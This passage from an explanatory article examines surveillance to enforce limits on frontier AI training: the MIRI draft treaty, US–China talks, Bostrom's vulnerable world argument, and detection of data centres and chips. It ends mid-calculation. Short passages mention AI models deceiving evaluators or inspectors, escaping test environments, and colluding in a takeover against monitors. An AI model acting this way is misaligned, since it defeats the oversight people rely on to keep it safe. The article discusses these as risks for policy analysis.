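# Surveillance to enforce limits on AI development, and its legal and ethical limits

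## What policing AI development by surveillance means

Policing AI development by surveillance means watching the chips, buildings and people involved in developing advanced AI, to find and stop anyone who breaks a limit on that development. The limit might come from a treaty, a national law, or the wishes of a stronger rival. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They are usually meant, above all, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it.

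Parts of such a system already exist, such as export controls on chips, but nobody yet monitors AI development as a whole. One of the most detailed designs is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit.

### Why frontier AI leaves physical traces

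An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model does better at its task. Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a job. Both take compute, which means both the computing work and the chips that do it. The unit of that work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it uses.

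Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the MIRI draft uses. At half that speed, one H100 would need about 32,000 years to train Grok 4. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 117,000 of them. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw around 80 megawatts, not counting cooling.

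A project like that is hard to hide. Somebody has to buy the chips from a short list of manufacturers, put up a building and find the electricity. Scher and colleagues rest their case for verification on exactly this: AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier work takes thousands of them, and most come from Taiwan. (How well satellites, power records and inspectors could actually find a data centre is a separate matter.)

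The finished model is much harder to police because it is a file. Once other people have downloaded a copy, its developer has little power to withdraw it. Most designs therefore target training, before a dangerous system exists. Scher and colleagues argue that if one did exist, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would take far more invasive measures.

### Surveillance, verification, espionage and enforcement

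Writers on this subject often confuse surveillance, verification, espionage and enforcement. Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people, places or equipment, with or without consent. A regulator that logs the electricity use of every large building in a region is conducting surveillance, whether or not any rule about AI exists. Verification is narrower because the parties have agreed on both a rule and a way to check it. Under the MIRI draft, for example, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the training site and approve a large run before it could begin. Espionage is secret collection without consent, as when an intelligence service breaks into a company's network to learn how big its next model will be. Enforcement is action to stop or punish a violation, as when a government cuts off a violator's supply of chips or bombs its data centre.

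Arms-control treaties have long let each side use its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, to check the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues define the term to also include cyber and signals collection. Under that definition, a hack that would ordinarily count as espionage could count as verification, and a state that signed such a treaty would arguably be consenting to a good deal of spying on itself.

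### Who watches whom

States can agree to monitor each other without a third party overseeing them, as Washington and Moscow did in their missile treaties. Each side did its own checking under procedures both had accepted.

A state can also police a rival that has not agreed to any limits. The United States does this to China through its chip controls. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new steps cover data centres outside China where Chinese entities rent computing power. Companies can also police rivals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants restrictions on unauthorised distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. To detect distillation by a rival,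 a developer has to monitor how customers use its model.

Another idea is a single global authority that polices everyone, including the great powers, and is defined by the fact that no state could veto it. It might be a body of human officials or, in more speculative versions, an AI system to which humans have handed the job. Nothing in current diplomacy comes very close. Xi Jinping used the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, but the tasks listed in Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* are setting governance rules and boosting cooperation, not carrying out inspections or imposing penalties.

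It matters which of these arrangements a person means, because objections to one often don't apply to another. The fear of a world government is a serious argument against a single authority but a much weaker one against two rivals who inspect each other. The risk of war is greatest when one power acts against another that never consented.

The MIRI draft fits different headings for different countries. For the United States and China, it is mutual monitoring. A country that refused to join would experience it as policing by foreign powers, because it would lose access to AI chips and the means of making them. A small country that joined without a top-level seat would face something close to a global authority, because it could not block decisions as the United States and China each could.

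In all of these arrangements, AI is both the thing being watched and an obvious tool for watching, because satellite images, customs records, power data and training code soon add up to more than human analysts can read. The MIRI draft leaves room for that use, since existing models could keep running. But Zhao points out that China's own AI safety framework lists models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of test environments, among the risks of the technology. Unlike the Geiger counters that nuclear inspectors use, such a model might deceive the inspectors who relied on it to sift their evidence.

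### The MIRI draft in outline

The draft would create a coalition of states led by the United States and China. An Executive Council, with those two countries as its only initial members, would head the coalition. The Council would adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects) and appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, check what the chips are doing and keep the technical rules up to date. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could act alone to change the limits on training for thirty days.

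Those limits are measured in FLOP and work together with a cap on hardware. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is a "covered chip cluster" and may operate only in a monitored facility. The last column below shows how long a set of chips at that cap would take to reach each limit, calculated by assuming the chips run at half the H100's rated speed.

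| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time for 16 H100s to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval | About 15 days |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | – |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | About 5 months |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | About 4 years |

Scher and colleagues argue that the hardware cap would make an illegally large training run on unmonitored chips "infeasibly slow". That seems right for a new model, because the run would occupy half a million dollars' worth of chips for four years and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. The claim is weaker for further training of an existing model, because a patient group could pass the legal limit in five months.

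For runs in the monitored band, the developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques from an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities during training, the Technical Body could order a pause. It could also exempt work it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even if the training used enough compute to fall under the ban. The coalition would presume that anyone who trained outside these rules was aiming for superintelligence.

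The draft would ban training runs far smaller than the largest current ones. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the draft allows, according to a 2025 estimate. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, since a 2024 Epoch study that Scher and colleagues cite put the growth in frontier training compute at four to five times a year. Even modest models would exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5×10^24.

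The draft sets the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute. On the historical trend that the draft relies on, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After two years, a training run at the legal limit would match one of 9×10^24 FLOP with today's methods, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 took. A limit on compute alone would therefore become less effective over time, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. This extends surveillance from machines to the people who do the research.

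A limit below the existing maximum has precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, forced its parties to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, to be revised in negotiation. They expect enforcement to begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but the text also provides for "Protective Actions" that extend to cyber operations and military strikes.

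### The politics in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI training exists, and nothing that the United States and China have announced together would create one.

The most concrete commitments come from companies. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees. They would test models during development, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Zhao stressed to The Indian Express that this is a proposal, not part of American regulation. Amodei also ties it to measures that would keep the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China, so the Chinese government has reason to see it as a competitor's plan as much as a safety plan.

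Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They have since agreed on deadlines, according to *EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. By 31 December 2026 they are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models, and by 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their technical controls. Auditors hired by the companies provide much weaker oversight than inspectors who can refuse permission for a training run.

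China's binding AI rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, and they impose some duties before a service launches. But the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so a laboratory that trained a model and kept it in-house could largely avoid them. The Chinese framework that covers deception and escape from test environments is only guidance.

The United States and China have so far done little more than talk. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quoted Trump as saying that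 the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claiming a lead of at least a year. In 2025, the MIRI team had guessed that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If Trump's figure is more accurate, the United States has more room to slow down than the MIRI team thought, though he drew the opposite conclusion.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations before the next meeting. He wanted the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed that in his prepared remarks he left open whether the incident channel was working yet.

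Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should start on the decision of an AI alone. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary was looser. It mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Volný's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report also notes that Joe Biden and Xi made a similar pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. The pledge covers the use of AI in war and does not limit what AI either country can train.

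Trump's own statements that week were mixed. At the Asia-Pacific summit he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Back in Washington a day later, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Even the phrase was a change, because Trump had argued that regulation would help China win. The announcement is also the only opening so far for the kind of agreement that the MIRI draft would need from the American and Chinese governments.

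British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes instead to use his country's G20 presidency, which starts this month, to win an international "pact" on AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The United States and China would both have to approve it, and few people know what form it would take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico.

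## The argument that dangerous technology requires surveillance

The argument for watching everyone to stop a dangerous technology is older than the current proposals for AI. Its best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

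The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the world's present condition, and it has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. There is no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary a great deal. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

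"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how much harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

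### Easy nukes and other vulnerabilities

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Bostrom thinks secrecy would have failed. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. After a few cities had burned, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, paid informants and executed people for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic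 one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

One bomber could not end civilisation this way, but among billions of people there would plausibly be hundreds who would each destroy a city. Other technologies could be dangerous for different reasons, and Bostrom sorts them into four types.

| Type of vulnerability | How the devastation would happen | What Bostrom thinks could prevent it |
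|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | Extremely reliable preventive policing |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Effective global governance |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global governance, in some cases with more policing |
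| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology whose hidden danger they have missed, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

Superintelligence appears only in a footnote, as a possible case of Type 2a. In a race, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would do much to solve problems of this type. It might help make treaties verifiable, but it could also make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that firmly controlled their own populations. The paper's case for watching every citizen therefore doesn't apply to AI development, at least while frontier training takes a hundred thousand chips.

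That could change if algorithms keep improving. After ten years on the trend that the MIRI draft relies on, training a model to match Grok 4 would take about 8×10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in under two weeks, and the draft would not require anyone to report it. AI would then look much more like easy nukes. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is pushing the world towards such scenarios at all.

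### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. The name comes from a prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer, send the police or dispatch a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

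The tag could expose work that chip inspectors would miss, such as two researchers working out a better training method on a laptop. It would capture every screen and keystroke, so the authorities would not need to break encryption.

Bostrom's cost figure is an assumption about the future. He writes that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.2 trillion a year. He adds that savings on ordinary policing, courts and prisons might more than cover this if the system worked as advertised.

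### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom describes his conclusion as a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He declines to judge the overall balance, although people often quote his panopticon as a recommendation. He says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of the other ways a government could use such a system. He lists several dangers only briefly because he thinks they are well known. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His practical suggestions are modest, such as tracking key laboratory materials and running background checks on staff in certain biology labs.

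The policy summary at the head of Bostrom's paper says that a general capacity to deal with inventions of the easy-nukes type would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that critics misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only if a specific biological black ball turns up. That is fair to the passage in question, but the summary is broader, so Bostrom is more of an advocate than the commenter allows, though less of one than his critics suppose.

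His argument depends heavily on timing. A reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, and the warning might come only days or hours before the disaster. So he considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could simply switch the system on. As a safeguard, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

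### The AI Nanny

Another idea is to have an AI do the policing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wondered whether this might be the best path forward. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes an AI with "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would prevent the Singularity, either permanently or until people understood how to go through it safely. The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself far beyond human ability.

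Goertzel's proposed system would be somewhat smarter than a human, connect to a worldwide surveillance network, and control robots. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry on the proposal, the system would block any technology that could hinder it, reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, and hand over control to another AI at a preset time. Goertzel accepts that it would bring its own risks but thinks it may be a necessary evil.

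The entry also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making such a system safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making any powerful AI act reliably in human interests. The Nanny is meant to buy time to solve those same problems, so if they are right, anyone who could build one safely would have little need for it. The objection would not apply to a less capable AI that only sorted satellite images, but people would then have to enforce the limits themselves.

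### The argument applied to AI

Put in terms of AI, the case for surveillance has five premises.

1. Some AI development could devastate civilisation.
2. Someone would pursue it if nobody stopped them.
3. Defence and deterrence would not be enough.
4. Surveillance could detect the work in time.
5. The cost in liberty is worth paying.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which is a much stronger claim than the first premise. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds no proof of that claim. Nobody knows how hard it is to give such a system the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which gave humans a taste for ice cream rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible, but engineers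 can pause training to run tests, and nobody could do that with evolution. Even a hostile superintelligence might fail, because intelligence is not the same as power. These are good objections to the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they do little to show that it couldn't, and Kraus says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Bostrom's threshold is lower than extinction, so an AI that caused a billion deaths and was then defeated would come close to meeting it.

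*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This matters less for AI than it would for easily made nuclear weapons, because a developer could cause a catastrophe by wrongly believing that its system was safe. Some companies already plan openly to build superintelligence and have strong commercial reasons to succeed. A better objection is that developers also want to live, and would stop if the evidence of danger became strong. Some surely would, but if each of 20 developers independently had a 5 per cent chance of going ahead anyway, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues have described a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take a step alone and the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Real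 developers are not independent, since they read the same research and watch each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

It is less clear whether defence would work. Kraus suggests that laboratories could guard their models better, and that cheap language models could check a more advanced AI's memory and messages for signs of malice. Billions of other AI agents might also resist a takeover by one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans could not steer those agents well enough to keep them loyal, and that the agents might collude. Neither side can prove its claims, because the systems in question do not exist. Deterrence is weak because it depends on people expecting to be caught and punished. Developers who sincerely believe that their project is safe, or that no one could punish them once it succeeded, have much less to fear.

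Bostrom also mentions restricting access to materials, a remedy that suits AI better than most of his examples. It fails for easy nukes because glass and batteries are everywhere. Advanced AI chips are less widely available, and a few companies make them. Governments that control the chips may be able to prevent dangerous training without watching the population, although they would still have to track where the chips go.

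Whether surveillance could work in time depends on three questions that Bostrom asks of any technology: how long the dangerous act takes, how visible it is, and whether an observer can tell it apart from things people should be free to do. Large training runs are slow and visible, since they take months and fill buildings. Telling dangerous runs from harmless ones is harder, because the code for both can look much alike. Even a system that stopped each attempt with 95 per cent reliability would have a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one of 20 attempts.

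Mass surveillance would also produce false alarms. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 8,300 such people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8.3 million innocent people. That many false alarms would make the panopticon unworkable. They would be easier to manage with a chip registry, because relatively few organisations own thousands of AI chips and inspectors could visit those organisations.

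Surveillance might even add to the danger. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose persecution in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade Earth. If more surveillance meant more repression, and repression radicalised more people, the authorities would be partly responsible for the growing threat they faced. A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković does not estimate how large the effect is. His argument also seems less relevant to companies that build AI for profit than to lone bombers. An AI researcher under constant watch would be more likely to move to a country outside the system than to become radicalised.

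### When the feared harm is extinction

The remaining premise is that averting the danger is worth the loss of liberty. The usual test is proportionality, which requires that an intrusion do no more harm than the danger justifies. Courts apply a legal version with its own rules, but the moral test breaks down when the danger is extinction.

A simple way to compare costs and benefits is to multiply the harm by its probability. If a surveillance programme reduced the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand, that would be equivalent, on average, to saving 830,000 of the 8.3 billion people now alive. A reduction of one in a million would still be equivalent to saving 8,300. If future generations count as well, the figures become vastly larger. By this calculation, reading everybody's email would seem justified, and so would much worse intrusions.

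In the easy-nukes world, Bostrom expects strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also argues that if a single malicious act could release a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates. If the facts were as he stipulates, it would be hard to say that he was wrong. The argument becomes a problem when someone uses it to justify the same powers against a danger that is only suspected.

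*Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by Porter and Gibbons, extends this reasoning from privacy to the right to vote. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that just rules are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society or their generation. Such people would badly want earlier generations to have avoided an existential catastrophe. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimizes this risk, because democracies have ignorant and irrational voters and politicians who think about the next election. They conclude that people choosing this way have a significant reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to stop treating equal votes as a requirement of justice and to permit experiments with liberal but undemocratic government.

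Porter and Gibbons keep freedom of conscience and the other basic liberties, but they say there might be reason to drop any of these that also got in the way of reducing existential risk. Their argument therefore sets no clear limit on which liberties could be dropped. It also requires little evidence, since the mere possibility that some untried system would be safer is enough to weaken the right. They admit that nobody knows which system would do best, and they do not dispute that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian states.

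Two corrections weaken the argument somewhat. First, the benefit of a surveillance programme is only the risk it removes beyond what milder measures would remove. If counting chips stopped nearly all dangerous training, cameras in people's homes could reduce only the small remaining risk, however terrible extinction would be. Second, surveillance could also contribute to an extreme harm. Porter and Gibbons, like the philosopher Toby Ord, count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. If a monitoring system made such a tyranny slightly more likely, that added probability would also have to be multiplied by the scale of the harm and counted against the system. These corrections make the calculation harder to manipulate, but they do not produce an answer, because nobody has good estimates of either probability.

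### Possible stopping points

One possible limit is to demand stronger evidence for more intrusive surveillance. Bostrom himself says that the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable, but specialists can disagree about that probability. In *Beneficial Precaution*, the law professor Edward Rubin asks what policymakers should do when some specialists predict that machines will soon design and build other machines, and others dismiss this as science fiction. Waiting for proof would not work if the proof would be the catastrophe itself. Instead, a plausible general danger might be enough to require the owners of large chip clusters to register them, while a search of someone's home would need evidence about that person. The MIRI draft falls short of this standard where it presumes that anyone who trains a model outside its rules is trying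 to build superintelligence.

A government could also commit itself to the least intrusive measure that works. Bostrom suggests several milder versions of his own scheme. For example, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might wear the tag, or the state might only bar suspects from buying dangerous equipment. Ćirković wants researchers first to map which technologies could be dangerous and how they depend on one another, so that governments could steer away from black balls in advance. This seems sensible, but a good map would also help anyone looking for a black ball. For AI, a rule of least intrusion currently favours watching chips over watching people. The rule gives no lasting protection, however, because the measure must also work. If dangerous training came to need only a handful of ordinary computers, the least intrusive measure that worked might be very intrusive.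 Ćirković accepts this, writing in a note that something like the panopticon could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky. In the same note he defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry (2023), who ask in *Existential security* whether the idea safeguards humanity or globalises power.

Surveillance to limit AI development does not yet have the broad public consent that Bostrom's argument relies on. He argues for policing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as blowing up a city. Most people do not condemn training a large AI model today. It is a legal business with government support in the leading countries, and many people use the results. The philosopher Peter Königs (2022) objects to mass surveillance partly because states use it to enforce laws whose legitimacy is in doubt, and a ban on training that most people did not understand or want would be open to the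 same objection. Supporters can answer that nearly everyone opposes human extinction, but people who agree on that still disagree about whether a given training run risks it.

Some of the people being monitored could consent more fully than others. An engineer who takes a job at a licensed laboratory, knowing that inspectors will read the code, has accepted the monitoring in a way that a neighbour whose electricity use the authorities record has not. Governments consent when they join a treaty, but not everyone they govern does, and countries that stay out have not consented at all.

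The strongest limit would be to make some rights absolute. Germany's constitution has an "eternity clause" that protects certain principles from amendment, and Schmidt cites it in *The Freedom of Future People* in connection with the freedom of the person. Many philosophers prefer rights that can be overridden once the harm of upholding them passes some threshold. But extinction exceeds any threshold, so such a right protects nobody from a government that sincerely believes extinction is at stake. Only an absolute right would rule out imprisoning a group of people when the authorities know that most of them are innocent.

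If a danger is real and only a forbidden search could find it, upholding an absolute right against that search means accepting some chance of catastrophe. For now, an absolute ban on routine surveillance inside homes would reduce safety very little, because nobody can train a frontier model at home. The ban would become riskier as better algorithms bring such training closer to being possible.

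## What can be detected about data centres and chips

Monitoring chips is an alternative to monitoring people only if a monitoring body can find the chips and establish what they are computing. Only large data centres are easy to find, and most tools for telling what a chip is doing are still proposals or have been tested only in laboratories.

### Satellite and thermal images

Commercial satellite photographs cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so even a small research group can look for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better: a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, rows of thin rectangular backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling towers with big round fans. A hall of the same size with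 only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The signs vary between countries. In China, substations are often indoors, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Cooling equipment is the best guide to a site's size, because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that Epoch's analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers in an image and infer the site's total power from them. They then need permits, company documents and data about chips to turn power into computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses this method to estimate that the site has the computing capacity of about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and runs on 237 megawatts.

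Photographs of a data centre's roof don't show which chips are inside. Epoch projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, or 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt as now. An analyst who guessed the wrong generation of chip could misjudge a site's computing capacity by a similar factor. Images also don't show who is using the chips, as Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

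Images are more useful for checking what companies and governments claim. The Federation's report compared photographs of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis with what the companies had announced, and found discrepancies. Construction takes months and is hard to disguise from above. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database updated in November 2026, combines images with permits to track this construction.

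According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), images stop being useful for identifying AI data centres below around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

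The main test behind that estimate used a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It detected every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small number of sites, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images. But as chips become more efficient, more computing could fit in a building too small to be spotted by satellite. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha, 10 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

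Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to have a distinctive heat signature, so infrared images might help to show whether a finished building is in use. Smelters and many factories also run hot, though. Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but these images also show only the outside, and a state that wants to hide a site can close its airspace.

### Electricity data

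An AI data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, uses about as much electricity at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. An analyst with access to a utility's records can therefore search for large, steady demand.

This works for large sites because there are few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. That is probably an undercount, but inspectors could still work through a list of that size. The list would also have to include cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that never close. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted it into a data centre.

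Searching electricity records does not work for small sites, because a cluster of 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts and millions of mid-sized businesses use electricity on that scale. The records belong to utilities, so a foreign government would need their cooperation to see them. A site with its own power plant might not appear in the records, although Epoch says almost every data centre eventually connects to the grid.

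### Chip sales records

A monitoring body could instead register each new chip at the factory and follow it to the data centre where it will run. Inspectors at a handful of plants could do this because the supply chain is so concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the specialised memory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear trade, where each sensitive good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making an AI chip are carried out by only one to three companies.

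The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

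Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, and those it identified hold about 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. Smuggled chips may not appear under their real owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a wide range that reflects how little is known about the trade.

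Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a search for one large building could miss a violation. The chips, however, all pass through the same few factories wherever they end up.

### Checking where a chip is

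A chip's owner could move it after it leaves the factory. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check a chip's location remotely, based on response times. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has had time to cover at most 2,000 kilometres, there and back:

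maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

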